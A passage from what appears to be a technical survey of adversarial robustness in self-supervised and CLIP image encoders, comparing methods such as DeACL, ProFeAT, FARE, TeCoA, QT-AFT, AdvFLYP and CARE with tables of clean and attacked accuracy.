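A harder test is to freeze an encoder trained on one dataset and fit the classifier on another. When Zhang, Tang and Cao moved their ResNet-34 from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, DAQ-SDP still raised clean accuracy, from 63.84% to 66.79%. The robustness gain didn't carry over, since PGD accuracy rose only from 40.66% to 40.75%, which is well within the variation between runs.

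Moving from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 gave a slightly better result:

| Method | PGD: linear probing (%) | PGD: full fine-tuning (%) | Clean: linear probing (%) | Clean: full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAQ-SDP | 26.83 | 53.08 | 57.66 | 86.83 |
| DeACL | 25.78 | 52.97 | 55.03 | 86.16 |
| TARO | 23.99 | 52.71 | 57.13 | 86.00 |

With a frozen encoder, DAQ-SDP was one point more robust than DeACL, but adversarial full fine-tuning reduced this lead to 0.1 points. DAQ-SDP trained on CIFAR-10 images reached 84.57% clean accuracy and 58.57% under PGD. With the encoder frozen, changing the training images lowered these figures by 27 and 32 points, far more than any choice of method did. Neither transfer experiment used AutoAttack, which matters because all the methods in the table, like DeACL, look more robust under PGD than under AutoAttack.

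Addepalli and colleagues used stronger attacks to test transfer from CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-100 to STL-10. The table gives a WideResNet's robust accuracy under AutoAttack for linear probing and under GAMA for full fine-tuning.

| Method | From CIFAR-10: linear (%) | From CIFAR-10: fine-tuned (%) | From CIFAR-100: linear (%) | From CIFAR-100: fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES (supervised) | 30.49 | 32.78 | 11.26 | 31.01 |
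| DeACL | 28.43 | 28.34 | 13.49 | 30.00 |
| ProFeAT | 31.65 | 36.04 | 19.46 | 31.23 |

ProFeAT comes first in every column. Fine-tuning narrowed the gaps between methods when Luo and colleagues trained and tested on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't always do so here. It reduced ProFeAT's lead over DeACL from 6.0 points to 1.2 for encoders trained on CIFAR-100, but increased it from 3.2 to 7.7 for those trained on CIFAR-10. After fine-tuning on Caltech-101, which has 101 object classes and only 2,416 training images, ProFeAT led DeACL by two to three points for both sets of encoders.

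On a ResNet-18, ProFeAT and DeACL had almost the same robust accuracy after transfer from CIFAR-10 to STL-10 (30.95% and 30.71%), well above the supervised encoder's 22.26%. On the WideResNet, the supervised encoder did better than DeACL, so which of these two transferred better depended on the network.

### Independent checks

DAQ-SDP appears to have no published independent replication. Its accuracies and gaps come from one team, which trained each encoder up to five times. The team's code is public, so others could add the missing AutoAttack measurement on training images with little effort.

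DeACL has had more outside scrutiny. When Addepalli and colleagues reran it on the ResNet-18, they also came within a percentage point of the published clean and PGD accuracies. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) applies DeACL's loss to existing pretrained encoders and tests them on several kinds of task. That work is evidence that the loss is useful in practice, but it doesn't check the CIFAR results.

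Most evaluations from 2025 and 2026 address other questions. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* uses CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but tests SimCLR and EMP-SSL, and it measures robustness with PGD. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* assumes a weaker attacker. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) studies supervised teachers that are already robust. The strongest of these reaches 73.71% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with a much larger network. None of these papers appears to rerun DynACL with AIR, TARO, DeACL and DAQ-SDP side by side, so the ranking at the top of the comparison still rests on a single paper and a lead of 1.2 points.

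## Adversarial fine-tuning of large pretrained encoders without labels

Nearly all the encoders compared so far were trained on small datasets of low-resolution images. Since 2024, several teams have instead started from CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images and their accompanying web text. One network turns images into vectors, and the other turns text into vectors. Training pulled the vectors of matching images and texts together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart, using the same kind of contrastive loss that SimCLR applies to two views of an image.

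CLIP can classify images without a linear layer, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP predicts the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. This lets researchers test one encoder on many datasets that it never trained on. In adversarial tests, the attacker changes only the image, not the prompts.

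The attacks in this work are smaller than those on CIFAR, usually between 1/255 and 4/255, so the results can't be compared with accuracies at 8/255. Even within this range, accuracy can vary widely. One encoder described below scores 37.7% at 1/255 and 4.0% at 4/255. Results on CIFAR-10 aren't comparable either, because CLIP takes larger images. Resizing a CIFAR image to 224 pixels square gives an attacker 150,528 values to change instead of 3,072.

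### FARE and the two-stage loss

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, wanted a robust image encoder that could replace the original in any system built on CLIP, without retraining the rest of the system. Their method is FARE, short for fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings. With $f_0$ for the original, frozen image encoder and $f$ for the copy in training, the loss for an image $x$ is

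$$\mathcal L_{\text{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|f(z)-f_0(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

PGD finds the attacked image $z$ whose features lie furthest from the original encoder's features of the clean image, and the weight update pulls them back. The loss contains no class names and no text. It closely resembles the loss of DeACL's student, but has one term where DeACL has two:

| | DeACL | FARE |
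|---|---|---|
| Clean features should match | the teacher's clean features | no separate term |
| Attacked features should match | the student's own clean features | the original encoder's clean features |
| The attack moves features away from | the teacher's clean features | the original encoder's clean features |
| Distance | one minus cosine similarity | squared straight-line distance |
| Source of the targets | SimCLR, trained on the same images | CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs |

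FARE doesn't need a matching term because the unaltered image is one of the permitted choices of $z$. A low loss therefore keeps the clean image's features close to the target and limits how far an attack can move them. For example, if the worst-case loss is 0.25, the features of the clean image and of every attacked version lie within 0.5 of the target, and therefore within 1.0 of each other.

FARE's drawback is that it can't weight clean accuracy and robustness separately. In ProFeAT, training the student to match the teacher's outputs directly on attacked inputs raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness. FARE uses a similar form of matching, which suits its purpose because a replacement encoder is of little use if it loses the original's abilities.

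The choice of distance also follows from that purpose. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, but the language models attached to CLIP use its features without rescaling them, so a change in length can upset them. Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that a small distance protects zero-shot classification. For any text $t$ with vector $\psi(t)$,

$$\big|\cos(f(x),\psi(t))-\cos(f_0(x),\psi(t))\big|\ \le\ \min\Big(\frac{2}{\|f_0(x)\|},\frac{2}{\|f(x)\|}\Big)\,\|f(x)-f_0(x)\| .$$

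If the original vector has length 10 and fine-tuning has moved it by 0.5, its similarity to any text has changed by at most 0.1. The inequality holds for any two vectors, so it also covers the features of an attacked image. A shift of 0.1 could still easily change the prediction, because CLIP's similarities are small. The average similarity between an ImageNet photograph and the prompt for its class is only about 0.29.

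FARE fine-tunes CLIP with two passes over ImageNet and ten PGD steps per update, which takes about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. This stage uses no labels and needs none, because the target vectors already contain what CLIP learned from human-written text. Schlarmann and colleagues say the method would work on any encoder with such an embedding, so the dependence on text comes from the choice of CLIP.

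### TeCoA and the price of a fixed list of classes

The earlier way of making CLIP robust was TeCoA, which Mao and others published in 2023. It is supervised adversarial training with the text encoder as the classifier. For an image with label $y$ and prompts $t_1,\dots,t_K$ for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, it minimises

$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log\frac{\exp\cos(f(z),\psi(t_y))}{\sum_{k}\exp\cos(f(z),\psi(t_k))}.$$

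This loss constrains the features only relative to those 1,000 prompts. Fine-tuning may shift them in any direction that keeps the ImageNet classes separate, including directions that distinguish two kinds of aircraft or flower.

Schlarmann and colleagues compared the methods on a ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer. They used the first two of AutoAttack's four attacks, with 100 steps each, so the robust accuracies may be slightly too high. "Unseen" is the average over 13 datasets not used in fine-tuning.

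| Encoder | Unseen: clean (%) | Unseen: 2/255 (%) | Unseen: 4/255 (%) | ImageNet: clean (%) | ImageNet: 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 | 80.2 | 37.3 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 | 74.2 | 16.6 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 | 75.2 | 44.3 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 | 70.4 | 33.3 |

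TeCoA is clearly better on ImageNet, as expected, since it trains on ImageNet's labels. On unseen datasets, FARE keeps about seven points more clean accuracy than TeCoA at either training size.

FARE's half-point lead in robust accuracy at 4/255 is less reliable. It comes almost entirely from PCAM, a set of medical images with two classes, where FARE scores 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under attack. An encoder that gave every image the same answer would score about the same. Without PCAM, the averages are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA. FARE classifies more of the clean images correctly (62.1% against 54.6%), but the attack makes it misclassify more of them.

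The replacement also works inside larger systems. Schlarmann and colleagues put the encoders into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and tried to make it output a sentence of the attacker's choosing, such as advice to sell stocks. With the original CLIP encoder, the attack succeeded on all 150 attempts at 2/255. With encoders trained at 4/255 by either FARE or TeCoA, it never succeeded, even at 4/255 and with 10,000 steps. LLaVA describes images better with the FARE encoder than with the TeCoA one. On a captioning benchmark without attacks, it scores 115.5 with the original encoder, 102.4 with FARE trained at 4/255 and 88.3 with TeCoA trained at 4/255. Under attacks of 4/255, it scores 3.1 with the original encoder, 40.9 with FARE and 35.3 with TeCoA.

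### Captions as a guide for the attack

Contrastive attacks can move an image's features a long way without crossing a class boundary, and the same may be true of FARE's attack. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) measured this fairly directly in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*. They attacked 10,000 ImageNet images in several ways and computed the average cosine similarity between the attacked image and the clean image, the prompt for its class, and a detailed caption.

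| Attack | Clean image | Class prompt | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| TeCoA (away from the class) | 0.597 | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| FARE (away from the clean features) | 0.271 | 0.170 | 0.157 |
| QT-AFT (away from clean features and caption) | 0.370 | 0.171 | 0.091 |

FARE's attack moves the features much further than TeCoA's does, yet leaves them closer to the correct class, so part of that movement does not contribute to misclassification. But FARE's attack weakens the features' match with the caption more than TeCoA's does, and a caption describes things that a class name omits.

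QT-AFT, the method of Waseda and colleagues, adds the caption to FARE's loss. For a batch of attacked images $z_i$ with captions $t_i$ and temperature $\tau$, it minimises

$$\sum_i\Big[\|f(z_i)-f_0(x_i)\|_2^2-\lambda\log\frac{\exp(\cos(f(z_i),\psi(t_i))/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\cos(f(z_i),\psi(t_j))/\tau)}\Big],$$

with $\lambda=10$, and the attack maximises the same quantity. The second term asks the encoder to pick out the image's own caption from those of the whole batch. A vision-language model writes the captions in advance, at about 50 words each. Nobody has to annotate the images, but the captioning model learned its language from people, so QT-AFT is free of manual labels without being free of human text.

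A smaller transformer, ViT-B/16, was trained at 4/255 and attacked at the same strength with AutoAttack on 1,000 images from each of 16 unseen datasets. The averages over those datasets were as follows.

| Method | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.3 | 21.8 |
| FARE | 50.3 | 22.4 |
| QT-AFT with class names instead of captions | 49.7 | 23.3 |
| QT-AFT | 51.6 | 25.8 |

Most of the gain comes from the captions, since using class names instead in the same loss raises robust accuracy only a point above FARE's. PCAM again inflates FARE's average, because FARE scores 48.0% there with and without an attack. Without PCAM, QT-AFT's lead over FARE grows from 3.4 points to 3.9, and TeCoA is about a point ahead of FARE.

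Waseda and colleagues also altered the captions to see which words matter. Removing the nouns lowered robust accuracy by 2.6 points, removing adjectives and adverbs by 1.5, and shuffling the words by 1.8. Keeping only the nouns reduced it by just 0.2, which fits poorly with the idea that descriptive words are essential. Each figure seems to come from one training run, so these results are weak evidence.

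On the larger ViT-L/14, QT-AFT's advantage in robustness is uncertain. Its robust accuracy at 4/255 averages 24.7% over 12 unseen datasets, below FARE's 25.5% and TeCoA's 25.0%, although its clean accuracy is 2.6 points above FARE's. Here too the ranking depends on PCAM, where QT-AFT falls to 28.4%. On the other 11 datasets, it leads FARE by 0.8 points.

### Web images and the size of the training attack

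TeCoA, FARE and QT-AFT all fine-tune on ImageNet, a much narrower dataset than the one CLIP learned from. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead continues CLIP's own training with attacked images. Its method, AdvFLYP, takes one million image-text pairs from the web and perturbs all the images in a batch together to raise CLIP's contrastive loss. It then trains the image encoder to match each attacked image with its text, while the text encoder stays frozen. People wrote the texts that accompanied the images online, but not as labels for this purpose.

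Web texts often describe their images poorly, and training on them can distort the features. The full version therefore adds two penalties. The feature penalty keeps the features of an attacked image close to those of the clean image and to those that the original CLIP gives the attacked image. FARE, by contrast, passes only clean images through the original encoder. The score penalty does the same as the feature penalty, but for the similarity scores between images and texts. The feature penalty alone raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points and left robustness almost unchanged. Using only the score penalty raised robust accuracy by 2.5 points and slightly lowered clean accuracy.

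Xing and colleagues trained every method at 1/255 on a ViT-B/32, a transformer with coarser patches, and tested on 14 unseen datasets. PMG-AFT is a version of TeCoA that also keeps the predictions close to the original CLIP's.

| Method | Clean (%) | AutoAttack, 1/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 2/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| FARE | 59.45 | 20.97 | 3.42 |
| TeCoA | 51.35 | 32.17 | 16.57 |
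| PMG-AFT | 54.25 | 33.89 | 17.00 |
| AdvFLYP | 54.27 | 34.94 | 19.01 |
| AdvFLYP with both penalties | 55.84 | 37.74 | 20.35 |

AdvFLYP is the most robust. FARE loses only 2.6 points of clean accuracy, but it is 11 points less robust than TeCoA, although other teams found the two about equally robust.

The size of the training attack probably explains much of the disagreement. With training at 4/255, FARE and TeCoA are within about a point of each other on unseen datasets for all three transformer sizes. With training at 2/255, they are level against attacks of that size, but FARE is 6.5 points behind against attacks of 4/255. With training at 1/255, FARE is behind everywhere. Perhaps a very small attack moves the features so little that the encoder can keep FARE's loss low while hardly changing. Xing and colleagues, who were testing FARE as a rival, also trained with two PGD steps instead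 of ten. A fairer comparison would increase the size of FARE's training attack until its clean accuracy matched AdvFLYP's, then compare robustness.

*Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduces TGA-ZSR, which adds a penalty on the parts of the image that the class name draws attention to, and reports a gain of 23.84% in robust accuracy over FARE. In tests by Xing and colleagues, it was the second most robust method under ten-step PGD at 1/255, with 37.93%. It scored only 0.07% under AutoAttack at the same size, a problem that testing with PGD alone would have hidden. Waseda and colleagues measured 10.3% under AutoAttack at 4/255, and another team that retrained it at 4/255 got 23.3%. Either its robustness depends heavily on the training settings or one of the reimplementations is faulty.

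### Combining a supervised and a label-free encoder

That other team's method is CARE. Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, start from the observation that TeCoA is better on ImageNet and FARE on other data, and train both at once:

1. Make three copies of CLIP's image encoder, one to train with TeCoA's loss, one to train with FARE's, and one to hold the result.
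2. For each batch, compute a shared starting perturbation that disturbs both trained encoders. Each encoder then continues the attack with its own loss.
3. Update the TeCoA encoder with an extra term that pulls its clean features towards those of the FARE encoder. Update the FARE encoder with an extra term that pulls its clean class scores towards those of the TeCoA encoder.
4. Move the third encoder's weights a thousandth of the way towards the average of the other two.

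The extra terms in step 3 keep the two encoders from diverging, which would make an average of their weights useless. Only the third encoder is kept, so the result takes no more compute to run than CLIP. CARE isn't a label-free method because its TeCoA half needs ImageNet's labels.

On the ViT-L/14, with training at 4/255, CARE scored 62.2% on clean unseen images and 34.5% at 4/255, compared with 61.1% and 32.4% for FARE. Leaving out PCAM raises CARE's lead over FARE in robust accuracy from 2.1 points to 3.5. On ImageNet, CARE also beat TeCoA at 4/255, by 47.1% to 44.3%. The TeCoA and FARE figures are identical to those of Schlarmann and colleagues, so they were probably copied, and CARE may have been tested with a slightly different attack. If CARE was tested against all four AutoAttack attacks and the others against only two, the comparison understates CARE's lead.

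Nguyen and colleagues also retrained every method on the ViT-B/32. At 4/255 on unseen datasets, CARE scored 25.6%, FARE 23.5% and TeCoA 23.0%, so CARE's lead over FARE was again 2.1 points. But on ImageNet, this smaller CARE encoder was three points less robust than TeCoA.

Much of CARE's gain on unseen data seems to depend little on averaging. At the end of training, the FARE encoder inside CARE alone scored 33.3% on unseen datasets at 4/255, about a point above ordinary FARE and a point below the combined encoder.

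The newest work also uses language. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) limits how far an image's features may drift from the original encoder's, and sets each image's limit according to how the frozen text encoder responds near it. FARE penalises drift equally in every direction, but if some directions hardly affect the match with any text, there is little reason to penalise drift along them.

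### Whether large-scale pretraining is enough

CLIP is fairly decisive evidence that learning from a very large number of images does not make an encoder robust without methods like these. After training on 400 million image-text pairs, its accuracy under adversarial perturbations of size 2/255 was 0.0% on ImageNet and on 12 of the 13 other datasets, and 0.1% on the last.

Encoders that learn from images alone might be more robust than CLIP, which also learned from text. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* compares seven such encoders with a supervised one, all ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet without adversarial examples. The score under attack is an average over many attacks, both image-specific and universal, with and without full access to the network, so it doesn't correspond to a single threat model or perturbation size.

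| Encoder | ImageNet: clean (%) | ImageNet: attacked (%) | Other datasets: clean (%) | Other datasets: attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.6 | 40.5 | 80.5 | 40.3 |
| BYOL | 74.6 | 38.9 | 78.7 | 36.6 |
| VICReg | 71.3 | 37.0 | 79.9 | 37.7 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 | 36.5 | 80.3 | 37.8 |
| Supervised | 76.1 | 34.5 | 74.6 | 31.2 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 34.2 | 80.7 | 35.6 |
| SwAV | 75.3 | 32.6 | 79.2 | 32.4 |
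| SimCLR | 68.9 | 32.1 | 73.1 | 33.0 |

The study concludes that self-supervised encoders are generally more robust than the supervised one. With a frozen encoder and a linear classifier, all seven self-supervised encoders are more robust on the other datasets, but only four are on ImageNet. The difference narrows considerably after ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network. An encoder's weakness to image-specific attacks on ImageNet is then barely correlated with its weakness on the new task (the rank correlation falls from 0.79 to 0.12). For universal perturbations, the correlation stays high, at 0.83 with a linear classifier and 0.88 after fine-tuning. In segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, all eight encoders lost about three-quarters of their score under attack.

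An encoder can raise its average score over many attacks by resisting only the weak ones. On CIFAR-10, strong PGD attacks reduced the self-supervised encoders to almost zero accuracy, and the supplement to the same study reports 0% for the supervised encoder too. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, also reduced all eight encoders to almost zero. The encoders differed on weaker attacks, such as a single gradient step, where scores ranged from 19% to 43% and the supervised encoder did best. None of the encoders is robust to the strongest attacks, so none has a robustness advantage that fine-tuning could remove.

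More pretraining doesn't change robustness much. Training SwAV and MoCo v3 for longer improved their resistance to image-specific attacks by about one point. The robustness of DINOv2, a successor to DINO trained on far more images, was not consistently high or low.

Pretrained features can help adversarial training, but they don't replace it. Diffusion-model features raised a robust CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack by only about half a percentage point. The 2026 defence for existing SimCLR, BYOL and DINO encoders still relies on adversarial tuning, even against an attacker with only partial access.

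### The gap that nobody measured

None of the papers on CLIP appears to report robust accuracy on the images used for fine-tuning, so the robust generalisation gap of these encoders is unknown. The papers use "overfitting" to refer to the difference in accuracy between ImageNet and unseen datasets, which also depends on how difficult each dataset is. The original CLIP, before any adversarial fine-tuning, correctly classifies 99.3% of the clean images in STL-10 but only 31.8% of those in FGVC, where the task is to identify the model of an aircraft. Overfitting to the fine-tuning images cannot explain that difference.

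Measuring the real gap would be easier for CLIP than for a CIFAR encoder. CLIP's text prompts serve as the classifier, so nobody has to fit a linear layer to the training images, and any gap must come from the encoder. I would guess that the gap is small for FARE, because it passes over 1.2 million images only twice and has little opportunity to memorise them.

Clean accuracy is better documented. Fine-tuning the ViT-L/14 at 4/255 lowered clean accuracy on the 13 unseen datasets by 18.9 points with TeCoA, 12.0 with FARE and 10.9 with CARE. At 2/255, FARE lowered it by 6.1 points. Pretraining on 400 million pairs therefore doesn't remove the trade-off, even for attacks at most half the size of those used on CIFAR.

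Fine-tuning on more data reduced the loss of clean accuracy and improved robustness. With 100,000 web pairs, the full version of AdvFLYP scored 53.66% on clean images, a loss of 8.4 points, and 31.79% under AutoAttack at 1/255. With a million pairs, it scored 55.84% on clean images, a loss of 6.2 points, and 37.74% under attack. Both scores were still rising with the number of pairs, which agrees with the view of Raghunathan and colleagues that much of the trade-off comes from a shortage of data.

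Not all of the drop in accuracy is due to the attacks, because fine-tuning CLIP on a narrower task can damage its general abilities even with clean images. Separating the two effects for TeCoA and AdvFLYP would take a control run without attacks. FARE doesn't need one, because without attacks its training loss is zero from the first step and the encoder never changes. Its entire 12-point drop at 4/255 is therefore due to training on attacks.
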